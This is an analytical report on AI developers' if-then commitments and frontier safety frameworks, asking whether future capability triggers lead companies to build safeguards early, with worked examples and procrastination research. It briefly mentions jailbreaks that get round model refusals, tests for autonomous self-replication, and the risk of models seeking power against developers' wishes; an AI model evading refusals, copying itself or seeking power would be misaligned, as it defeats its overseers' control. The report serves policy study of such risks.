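# If-then commitments and whether they make AI developers build safeguards in advance

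## What an if-then commitment is

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model reaches a specified dangerous capability, its developer will either have specified safeguards in place or delay further development or release. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and regulators can impose them. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers of large AI models have published policies of this kind under different names. The general term is "frontier safety framework", where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.

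The promise is conditional because nobody knows when, or whether, a given danger will arrive. Strong safeguards are expensive and can take a long time to develop. Applying them to every model would burden many harmless ones, but a developer that waited for the danger to appear might not have time to build them. Advocates of if-then commitments hoped that companies would start work on safeguards early if they had promised to have them ready for some future model. This report examines whether companies have done so.

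### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky set out the idea at length in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. He had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The "if" is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire capability. Developers define these thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its cyberattack threshold by harm, so a model reaches it by giving attackers enough help to add expected damage "at severe scale". OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's.

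The developer runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. The "then" is a set of safeguards, with a pause clause in case they are late. METR also wanted accountability, meaning some way for outsiders to see that the developer is keeping its promise and not changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

If-then commitments are for safeguards that need long preparation or even invention. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives as examples refusals that hold up against determined users, security that prevents theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it), and assurance that the model will not seek power against its developers' wishes. He reasons that a quick and cheap measure needs no commitment, because the developer can adopt it once the risk it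 removes looks at all plausible.

Tests take time, and a model can improve between rounds, so developers add a safety buffer by setting their test thresholds somewhat below the level that worries them. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to testing its models each time their effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. If a model just misses a threshold, its effective compute can grow at most fourfold before the next round, short of the sixfold growth where the danger lies. The remaining factor of 1.5 leaves room for training to continue while the testers finish.

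Some commitments also have an escape clause, which lets a developer go ahead without the safeguards if its rivals are doing so. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post from September 2023, sets strict terms for using one. The developer must believe that its rivals' progress poses an unacceptable risk, and it must have exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own work is no longer safe. Karnofsky's one-line version is looser, though he refers readers to METR's wording for the detail. It would release a company once some rival outside the commitment "is close to building more capable models than ours".

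### A worked example: advice on weapons

Karnofsky's main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and few of those who do would want to. A model that could coach an amateur through the work, for instance by diagnosing a failed step from a photograph, would give any user an expert adviser.

His threshold assumes a would-be attacker who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He doesn't specify there how much damage counts as catastrophic. In the later paper he looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of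 more than $10 billion.

The commitment then requires two safeguards. First, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could get round the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and nobody knew when that problem would be solved. Second, the developer must store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so the first safeguard would fail if the weights were stolen or if the developer published them, as developers of open models do. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs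 appear.

The direct way to test whether a model has reached the threshold would be to tell novices to build and release a weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, but Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes.

- Volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the weapon.
- A human expert plays the part of the model over a chat channel. The transcripts show where novices get stuck, and testers turn them into automated questions.
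- Testers quiz the model on chemistry and biology. This was the commonest method in 2024.

A model that does badly on the quizzes is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it would be a good one. Easy tests therefore stop being reassuring as models improve. Karnofsky's answer is the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes that, there is no practical way to show that it lacks the capability, and he thinks the developer should arguably act as if it were dangerous. Tests can also understate a model's ability if different prompts, further training or extra tools would improve its performance. They can overstate it if the model has memorised similar questions.

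The safeguards need checking too. To test refusals, a "red team", perhaps from outside the company, tries to extract dangerous help, and the developer may treat the safeguard as sufficient only if the team fails. Such a test can show in an afternoon that refusals do not work. Security is harder to certify, because it depends on many separate practices and a weakness in one can undermine the rest. Karnofsky points to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on how much protection model weights need against different kinds of attacker, but a company can follow a security standard for a long time without learning whether it would stop a capable thief.

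### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published a post on the general idea. METR had been discussing the idea with several parties and gave much of the credit for it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI's framework came out in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. Karnofsky quotes all three companies' policies at length, and their terms for cases like the weapons example differ in important ways.

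| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | The model gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a threat ("high" risk) | The model significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
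| Safeguards | Strong misuse prevention, and security that attackers other than states are unlikely to defeat | Measures that bring the risk back to "medium", and hardened security for the weights | Graded menus of security and release measures, with no fixed link to particular thresholds |
| Pause clause | Pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Put release or development on hold, or add other protocols such as more precise early-warning tests |

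Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The safeguards in the table belong to ASL-3. Google DeepMind's first version was the loosest of the three. It had an "if" and a conditional pause, but the company would choose the "then" case by case. It also put off matching safeguards to thresholds until a later version.

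In the same month, May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how their safeguards would keep risk below those thresholds, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could do so. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates every public version of these frameworks and shows that seven of the twelve developers with a framework first published one in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to write it.

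Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitment" to an earlier paper, almost certainly the 2023 appeal by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They asked major AI companies to promptly lay out "if-then" commitments, meaning specific safety measures the companies would take if their systems showed specific "red-line capabilities". They wanted the commitments to serve as a stopgap until regulation was complete, and to be independently scrutinized.

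### What advocates hoped for

One hope was that people who disagree about the danger of AI could still agree on if-then commitments. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can support a commitment because they expect it to require safeguards soon, while a sceptic can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing.

If-then commitments were also meant as a model for regulation. METR wrote that voluntary policies would give the world "practice" for later rules, and Karnofsky imagined formal standards and audits within a year or two, followed by laws based on commitments that had already been tried. Something like this has happened. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they set their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define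 measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must therefore name a future trigger, but naming one does not necessarily lead them to start work on safeguards.

The remaining hope is that commitments lead developers to build safeguards early. METR expected a developer that adopted such a policy to work out which protective measures it most urgently needed to improve and plan for, and Karnofsky thought companies could draw up a schedule from forecasts of their own models' abilities. But a commitment might reassure sceptics and give legislators a text to copy without leading the company to build safeguards any earlier. Evidence on how the frameworks work in practice was still thin in early 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described their effectiveness as uncertain and noted that few outsiders had assessed whether companies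 comply.

### Neighbouring proposals

An if-then commitment lets development continue until a model nears the threshold, whereas an immediate pause would stop development whatever the tests show. METR amended its post in October 2023 because some readers worried that it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

A compute limit restricts the computing power used to develop AI. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals on extinction risk, includes a global limit. Such a limit applies to a large model whether or not it is dangerous, and enforcing it does not depend on capability testing, which is still a new science. Anthropic also used compute in its first policy, but only to decide when to test.

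A general safety pledge commits a company to be careful but doesn't specify what it must do or when. METR presented its idea as a way to turn such principles into promises that name a capability and a response. Real frameworks often fall in between. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve of them, found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

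### How many developers have one

By Zhu's count of September 2026, twelve developers have published a frontier safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, the leading European developer, signed the Seoul commitments, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that it publish a full framework. The institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

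Fewer than twelve companies have an if-then commitment in the full sense. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each company's policy contained in December 2025. Nine policies had capability thresholds, but only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 combined thresholds with conditions for halting both release and development. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, with Anthropic doing so in a February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

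## The argument that a future trigger produces work now

A promise about a future model changes what a company does this year only if the company plans backwards from that model. The advocates' case that it will do so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer expects one of its models to reach the capability threshold.
2. The required safeguard has a long lead time, so the developer can't produce it at short notice.
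3. Reaching the threshold without the safeguard would be costly for the developer.
4. The developer can see all of this in advance.
5. Therefore the developer starts work on the safeguard now.

Parts of this argument appear in several documents from 2023 and 2024, and Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper comes close to combining them. He imagines a company roadmap that begins, "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years". The company would then give its teams enough people and money to have jailbreak-proof restrictions and strong security by that date.

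Anthropic had already applied most of the premises to itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two and would take substantial effort, investment and planning to meet. When it announced the policy, Anthropic argued that the pause clause "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them would let it train larger models.

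Anthropic and Karnofsky also hoped for a "race to the top". If developers could build and release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they would compete to have good ones. Anthropic made this conditional on the leading developers all adopting such a policy as a standard. A developer that has made no such promise can release its model without the safeguards, so rivals that build theirs early gain no head start over it.

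Karnofsky quoted a statement from Anthropic as evidence that the argument worked in practice. The company said that its teams for security, trust and safety, red teaming and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 by the time it had ASL-3 models. This fits the argument, but it is the company's own description, with no figure for how many people it would have hired anyway. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic's account of the policy's first eight months, reported that about 8 per cent of the company's employees were working on security or something close to it. Anthropic expected that share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers, which is a reason to hire security staff even without a safety commitment.

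The premise about lead time also assumes that a company can't make up for a late start by spending more. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, gave some support for this in a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He was talking about research on training models, where a simple idea might take a day to try and a complicated one months. Researchers can run some of that work in parallel, but he thought this was hard when each experiment depends on what they learned from the last. Research on safeguards is probably similar. Hiring and routine engineering may be easier to speed up.

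### A worked example

Even if all four premises hold, the developer must still decide whether starting early is worth the money. The example below uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose the developer is equally likely to reach the threshold at any time from month 12 to month 36, and the safeguard takes 18 months to build. If the developer reaches the threshold before finishing the safeguard, it pauses until the safeguard is ready.

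If work starts now, the safeguard is ready in month 18. Of the 24 months in which the threshold could arrive, 18 fall after that, so the developer has a 75 per cent chance of being ready. In the other 25 per cent of cases, the threshold arrives between months 12 and 18, and the pause lasts up to six months, or three on average. The expected pause is therefore 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 months. The same steps give the figures for a later start.

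| Work starts | Safeguard ready | Chance of being ready in time | Average pause if late | Expected pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 18 | 18/24 = 75% | 3 months | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 months |
| Month 6 | Month 24 | 12/24 = 50% | 6 months | 0.50 × 6 = 3 months |
| Month 12 | Month 30 | 6/24 = 25% | 9 months | 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 months |

The numbers correspond to the premises. The range from month 12 to month 36 represents both the premise that the threshold will arrive and the premise of foresight, since the developer knows the range but not the date. The 18 months are the lead time, and the expected pause is the penalty for reaching the threshold without the safeguard.

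Waiting six months adds 2.25 months to the expected pause. In this example, starting now is better for the developer if avoiding those 2.25 months is worth more to it than putting off the expense of the safeguard for half a year. That may well be true for a company that depends on releasing new models. But the example leaves out that a developer that waits may learn more about what it should build. Anthropic acknowledges in *Reflections* that in such a fast-moving field it is often difficult to define safeguards, or even the methods for judging them, in advance. The gain from starting early also shrinks if the threshold is further away or the developer doubts that it would really pause.

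The developer in the example doesn't need a precise forecast. If it knew that the threshold would arrive in exactly month 24, the middle of the range, it could wait six months, finish just in time and lose nothing. It has a reason to start now only because the threshold might come as early as month 12. The premise of foresight therefore requires only that the developer take an early arrival seriously before any test has given a warning.

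### Where the pressure comes from

The example includes only the cost of a pause, but a commitment can also put pressure on a company in three other ways. Staff may fear the embarrassment of missing a public standard, they may all know that the goal has priority, and they may use the commitment as a plan for what to build.

Joseph described the pressure from a possible pause in commercial terms. Under Anthropic's policy, he said, "our safety teams are under the same pressure as our product teams", because a missing safeguard would keep a new model from earning revenue and gaining users. He liked that the policy's test is whether the company has succeeded, regardless of how much it has spent or how hard it has tried. An Anthropic employee, answering questions about *Reflections* on the forum LessWrong, mentioned more ordinary disruptions from a pause, such as moving people around and interrupting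 other projects.

How much a pause hurts a developer depends on what it stops. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. The framework also requires safeguards during development, but only at the "Critical" threshold. A developer whose safeguards are late at "High" therefore loses sales but can continue its research. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise makes the threat of a pause more believable but the pause itself less painful, and the argument works only if the threat is both believable and painful.

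Fear of embarrassment can push a company to build safeguards even if missing the standard would not lead to a pause. Looking back on the original aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that companies would try hard to avoid falling short of a standard they had publicly linked with safety, and that this "doesn't rely on commitments being ironclad". But it works only if somebody notices the failure. If a company has promised only "appropriate" security, outsiders may be unable to show that it fell short.

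Shared knowledge inside the company matters because a safeguard usually needs work from many teams. Researchers may build a filter, but it protects nobody until engineers put it into the product and somebody decides which customers may have exemptions. These people report to different managers, have other urgent work and disagree about what is dangerous. If they doubt that the others will prioritize the safeguard, they have a reason to work on something else first. A public goal backed by the company's leadership can assure each of them that the others will treat the safeguard as a priority.

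Anthropic took several steps that would spread this knowledge. Its first policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to report to the board every quarter on progress and any deficiencies. By May 2024 the company was also sending all employees quarterly updates on progress towards future safeguards. *Reflections* calls the policy "a powerful rallying point" and says that strong backing from executives had been essential, given the other demands on people's time.

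The commitment can also help a company that is willing to work on safety but doesn't know where to start. METR had expected this, and Anthropic reported a similar effect. Anthropic said that putting its policy into practice had brought up questions, projects and dependencies that it might otherwise have found later or never discussed, and that its security team had used the policy's descriptions of likely attackers to set priorities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was also meant to guide safety work. OpenAI would measure how dangerous a model was before any safeguards, then use the result to decide how much security the model needed and which safeguards to develop.

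In February 2026, Karnofsky said he thought most of the old policy's force had come from "making it common knowledge at the company" that a goal was public and had leadership's support. Anyone who endangered the goal, through action or inaction, would then meet resistance, and colleagues might take the matter to more senior people. In his experience, the policy had not made people sacrifice all their other objectives for the safeguards.

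He was well placed to see this, but he is not a neutral source. When he wrote his 2024 papers, he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. He disclosed in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the policy came out and joined the company full-time in January 2025, though he wrote the 2026 post in his own name. By then he had led the rewrite that dropped the commitment to pause, and colleagues were asking whether goals would be as effective without it. It helped his case to say that most of the policy's effect had not come from the pause.

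He did concede that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training. The effects of the pause clause and of shared priorities are also hard to separate, since Anthropic had both between 2023 and early 2026. Its leaders may have backed the safeguards partly because failing to have them ready could have halted the next model. His account is still the most direct evidence of how the pressure worked inside a company.

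If he is right, the argument at the start of this section gives the trigger too much credit. A team that starts work because everyone knows the goal has priority doesn't need to calculate an expected pause, and a goal without a capability threshold might motivate it just as well. The threshold would still help the company determine how strong the safeguard has to be and roughly when it has to be ready.

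### Forecasting the threshold

Anthropic's early forecast for ASL-3 was about right. In September 2023, it thought the requirements might become relevant within a year or two, and it put the safeguards into use 20 months later, in May 2025. An 18-month project started on the day the policy came out would have finished two months before then.

Developers find it easier to forecast how good a model will be in general than whether it will have a particular dangerous ability. Joseph recalled that small models up to GPT-2 had improved predictably with more computing power, which gave researchers the confidence to train the much more expensive GPT-3. In *Reflections*, Anthropic hopes that dangerous capabilities will follow similar smooth curves. *Reflections* also reports that each new generation of models had shown capabilities that the previous one lacked, which made the properties of future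 models "unusually challenging" to anticipate. Experts also disagreed about which risks to prioritize and how new capabilities might cause harm, even for chemical and biological weapons. A company could therefore predict a model's test scores correctly and still not know whether the model would be dangerous.

The early policies included regular forecasting. Anthropic promised an internal forecast before every training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and did not commit the company to anything. OpenAI wanted forecasts so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures", but it also made them one of the triggers for action. If OpenAI reached the "high" level of risk, *or expected to reach it*, it would harden its security by the time the model got there. This kind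 of clause is closer to the roadmap Karnofsky had in mind than one that applies only when a model fails a test, because it gives the company a duty while there is still time to carry it out.

One set of Anthropic's forecasts became public with its report on the tests of Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model in early 2024. The tests had "yellow lines", which are thresholds with a safety buffer built in. Staff informally estimated the chance that the same model would cross each yellow line after three more months of work on drawing out its abilities, with no further pretraining:

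- 30 per cent for the tests of autonomous replication, meaning the ability to copy itself and survive without human help
- 30 per cent for at least one of the tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- 5 per cent for the cyberattack tests.

These figures are useful, but they cover only the next three months. A developer that waited for such a forecast before starting an 18-month project would be more than a year late if the forecast came true. The figures also leave out the larger model that the company will train next, which is another way to approach a threshold. The Anthropic employee on LessWrong, who had contributed to the estimates, warned readers not to put much confidence in the 30 per cent. His own estimate had included much uncertainty about which tests the company would use in the next round.

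Safety buffers give developers an earlier warning, but may not give them enough time to build a safeguard. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind promised early-warning tests with an "adequate safety buffer" but didn't specify the buffer's size. Anthropic's buffer is a sixfold increase in effective compute, so how long it lasts depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If growth were tenfold a year, a rate assumed only for illustration, the buffer would last a little over nine months. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would need about twice as long.

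Anthropic's rule was stricter than a simple warning. If tests showed that a model was close to the next level and the required security was not ready, training had to stop immediately, while the model was still below the dangerous level. In the worked example, a six-month buffer would move the developer's deadline from between months 12 and 36 to between months 6 and 30. A developer that starts now and finishes in month 18 would then have only a 50 per cent chance of being ready and an expected pause of three months, the same as if it had started six months late without a buffer. A buffer therefore makes a developer less likely to build a dangerous model by accident, but the developer still needs to start early and has more reason to do so.

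Buffers have also proved hard to measure. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques in any case. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it changed the policy to account for the problem. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. This may well have improved the tests, but it also meant that a capability could go unnoticed for longer.

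Tests meant to give early warning will sometimes raise false alarms. METR worried about this from the start, because nobody knew whether testers could catch early signs of danger without constantly triggering them. Anthropic's first policy let the company investigate after a model failed a test. If the test was overly cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy and continue training. Developers need some procedure like this, but it weakens the pressure to build safeguards as a trigger approaches, because a developer may be able to keep training by improving its tests instead.

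The Anthropic employee's comments suggest that the company used its forecasts partly in this way. A high estimate, he wrote, could show that it was worth investing in harder yellow-line tests or in research on drawing out a model's abilities. Ideally, the company would keep its tests ahead of its models until the safeguards were ready. That is a reasonable way to avoid an unnecessary pause, and harder tests are useful safety work. But it means that a company can foresee a trigger and respond by measuring the danger more carefully, without starting work on safeguards any sooner.

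It also makes the trigger date harder to define. By May 2024 Anthropic had committed either to show that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities or to act as if they had them. The safeguards are therefore required once testers can no longer rule the capability out, which may be well before the model has it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

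Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each future model that was clearly more capable, without waiting for one to cross the threshold. In this case doubt about the threshold brought some safety work forward, though the work was a risk assessment, not a new safeguard.

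## The objection that distant triggers motivate little work

The developer in the worked example had a reason to start early because it might reach the threshold within a year. Critics doubt that a trigger several years away motivates much work today. They make several claims, some much stronger than others.

### When waiting costs nothing

Suppose the developer now expects to reach the threshold between month 48 and month 72, with every month equally likely. The safeguard still takes 18 months to build. If work starts now, the safeguard is ready in month 18, and if work starts six months later, it is ready in month 24. Both dates are well before month 48, so the expected pause is zero either way. The developer could even wait until month 30 and still finish in time for the earliest possible arrival. Until then it keeps its money and may learn more about what to build, so delay is rational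 even if it sincerely means to keep its promise.

This objection weakens the case for commitments less than it seems to. In month 36 the threshold will be 12 to 36 months away, as it was in the first example, and the developer will have the same reason to start at once. Waiting until the trigger is closer does harm only if the threshold comes sooner than expected or the safeguard takes longer to build than the expected 18 months.

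Now suppose the safeguard takes 120 months, perhaps because it depends on science that nobody has done yet. On average the threshold arrives in month 60. If work starts now, the safeguard is ready in month 120 and the average pause is 60 months. If work starts in month 6, the average pause is 66 months, so the full six-month delay is added to the pause.

But the developer has to believe that it would pause. A company facing a five-year halt has an obvious motive to change the rule instead. If it thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that it will rewrite the rule before the pause begins, the expected delay from waiting falls to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months. The table adds two intermediate cases.

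| Time to build the safeguard | Expected pause if work starts now | Expected pause if work starts in month 6 | Cost of waiting | Cost of waiting with a 95% chance of a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 months | 0 | 0.75 months | 0.75 months | 0.04 months |
| 120 months | 60 months | 66 months | 6 months | 0.3 months |
| 18 or 120 months, equally likely | 30 months | 33 months | 3 months | 0.15 months |

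In the last row, the developer doesn't know how long the safeguard will take, and that uncertainty alone is a reason to start. The developer might also learn from a few months of research which of the two cases it is in.

When the trigger is distant, the argument for early work holds only if the safeguard's lead time is long or unknown and the developer believes the penalty is real. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the longer a safeguard takes to build, the longer the pause the promise implies, and the harder it is to believe that any company would accept it. Karnofsky came to a similar view from experience. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a forcing function works best when its target is "ambitious but achievable", and says that he runs a faster five kilometres when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for the world record.

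### Discounting and procrastination

Companies also give less weight to delays that are far in the future. With the 120-month safeguard, the extra six months of pause come more than ten years from now. At a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, a delay ten years away counts for about a quarter of the same delay today, so the six months count for about as much as one and a half months now. Discounting weakens the incentive, but much less than a 95 per cent chance of a rewrite does.

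People also put things off and later regret it. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue analyse people who give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a job costs $100 if done now and $110 if done next month, and the person counts all future costs at 80 per cent. Next month's $110 then feels like $88, so the person waits, intending to do the job next month. When next month comes, the person faces the same comparison again. They find that when the costs are immediate, even a slight bias can do severe harm, but only to people who don't foresee that they will keep delaying. An if-then commitment could help a company that does foresee it, because the company can bind itself in advance.

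In *Procrastination on long-term projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2008) extended the analysis to projects with several stages. People who don't foresee their own delays may start a project and never finish it if the later stages take more effort. When they can choose how to divide the work among the stages, they are prone to choose a division that leads them to abandon the project. Frontier safety frameworks can easily follow this pattern, because a developer can write thresholds and run tests with fairly little effort and leave the most demanding stages, such as rebuilding its security or turning customers away, until last.

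Experiments on deadlines give the critics some support, although the tasks are small. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders and offered to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute online survey. The response rate was 6.6 per cent among people given a week, 5.5 per cent among those given a month, and 8.3 per cent among those given no deadline. The one-month deadline seems to have made people feel they could put the survey off. Only 21 people in that group replied in the first three days, compared with 34 in the one-week group and 41 in the group with no deadline.

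Setting no deadline may work less well for other tasks. In an earlier experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, which Knowles and colleagues review, students could earn $5 for themselves by returning a long questionnaire. Sixty per cent returned it when they had five days, 42 per cent when they had three weeks, and 25 per cent when they had no deadline. In both experiments, a short deadline worked better than a long one.

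Another experiment in the same review suggests that reminders could help. Dmitry Taubinsky found that extending a deadline from two days to 21 cut the completion rate from 59 to 42 per cent. When he sent reminders, the rates rose to 74 and 73 per cent. Anthropic's quarterly reports to its board on the state of its safeguards might work as reminders. But a company is more likely to put off a published goal for urgent work than to forget it, and a reminder may not help with that.

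Skilled professionals delay too, even under supervision. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, studied nearly two million applications to the US patent office, where examiners must process a set number every two weeks. The examiners completed about half of their first decisions on the last day of the period. They rejected more of these rushed applications, more often had to admit a mistake later, and took almost 50 days longer to finish reviewing them. The bunching at the deadline grew as soon as examiners began working from home, away from their supervisors. That looks more like procrastination than sensible planning, though Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that people can have good reasons for finishing work at a deadline.

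An examiner knows when the deadline is, but a developer may learn that it has reached a capability threshold only when the test results come in, too late for a final rush. This uncertainty gives a developer that plans carefully a reason to start early, as the first worked example showed, but it leaves one that tends to procrastinate without a fixed date to end the delay. These studies cover individuals over days or weeks, so we can't infer from them how much a large company will delay over several years.

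### Safeguards that nobody has specified

A developer can't schedule work on a safeguard it hasn't identified. Anthropic's first policy described its ASL-3 safeguards in some detail but gave only preliminary guidance on ASL-4. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the policy an "IOU on the most important questions" but thought this was probably acceptable. He saw perhaps a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would have written tests for ASL-4 and named some specific safeguards within two years, if models had not reached ASL-3 by then.

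Habryka roughly agreed with the number but worried about the other 40 per cent. In that case, he said, the policy would have persuaded people to stop criticising Anthropic for building dangerous AI, but the promised safeguards would never have appeared. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4.

Paul Christiano gave the best reply in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He believed that policies like Anthropic's were already reducing risk by "creating urgency around key protective measures". He also praised a rule requiring Anthropic to publish a definition of ASL-4, with a plan for testing, and get its board's approval before scaling past ASL-3. Under that rule, a fairly near trigger forces the company to specify what a more distant one will require.

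The rule only makes the company specify the safeguard earlier, though. If models move from one level to the next faster than the company can build the safeguard, it will still be late. Christiano expected ASL-4 to be hard to meet because it called for security against determined states, which he thought would be extremely difficult, and for an affirmative case that the model was safe, which would need "novel science". He wanted Anthropic to say more about ASL-4, or at least to describe more concretely how it would decide whether a set of measures was enough.

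Karnofsky gave another answer in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), where he pointed out that many different threats call for similar safeguards. Strong security for model weights, for instance, would probably help against dangers nobody has thought of yet, so a developer can start on it without knowing which threshold it will reach first. Three months later, Karnofsky argued that companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing early and improving repeatedly. A developer that follows this advice can start with a rough safeguard and improve it as the requirement becomes clearer.

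This works well for security and misuse filters, because weaker versions of these already exist. It helps less with showing that a very capable model won't seek power against its developers' wishes. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2026 that some of the main risks may not emerge until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study and fix beforehand.

Karnofsky also gave an example of a distant requirement that he thought was already producing work. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports, but only once its models reach a very high level of capability. He said this requirement already pushes the company to gain experience with such reviews and gives potential reviewers reason to expect demand for their work. Anthropic had already run a pilot covering one of its four threat models, and a review of its current report was under way.

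This example meets both conditions from the table. Nobody knows how long it will take to find a qualified reviewer with no ties to the company. The company can also expect to keep the promise, because a review costs far less than a pause. But Anthropic already wanted regular reviews as soon as possible, so it might have started them without the requirement.

### Doubters, and testing instead of building

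Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that if-then commitments appealed to sceptics partly because they might require "little beyond running evaluations". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made the same case in 2024, saying that a company only has to make a plan and test its models regularly until one crosses a tripwire.

That is a sensible way to win over a sceptical legislator, but it becomes a problem if the sceptic controls the budget for safeguards. In the first worked example, waiting six months added 2.25 months to the expected pause. A manager who sees only a 10 per cent chance that the threshold will ever be reached would expect the same wait to add less than a quarter of a month, and so would have almost no reason to build safeguards early.

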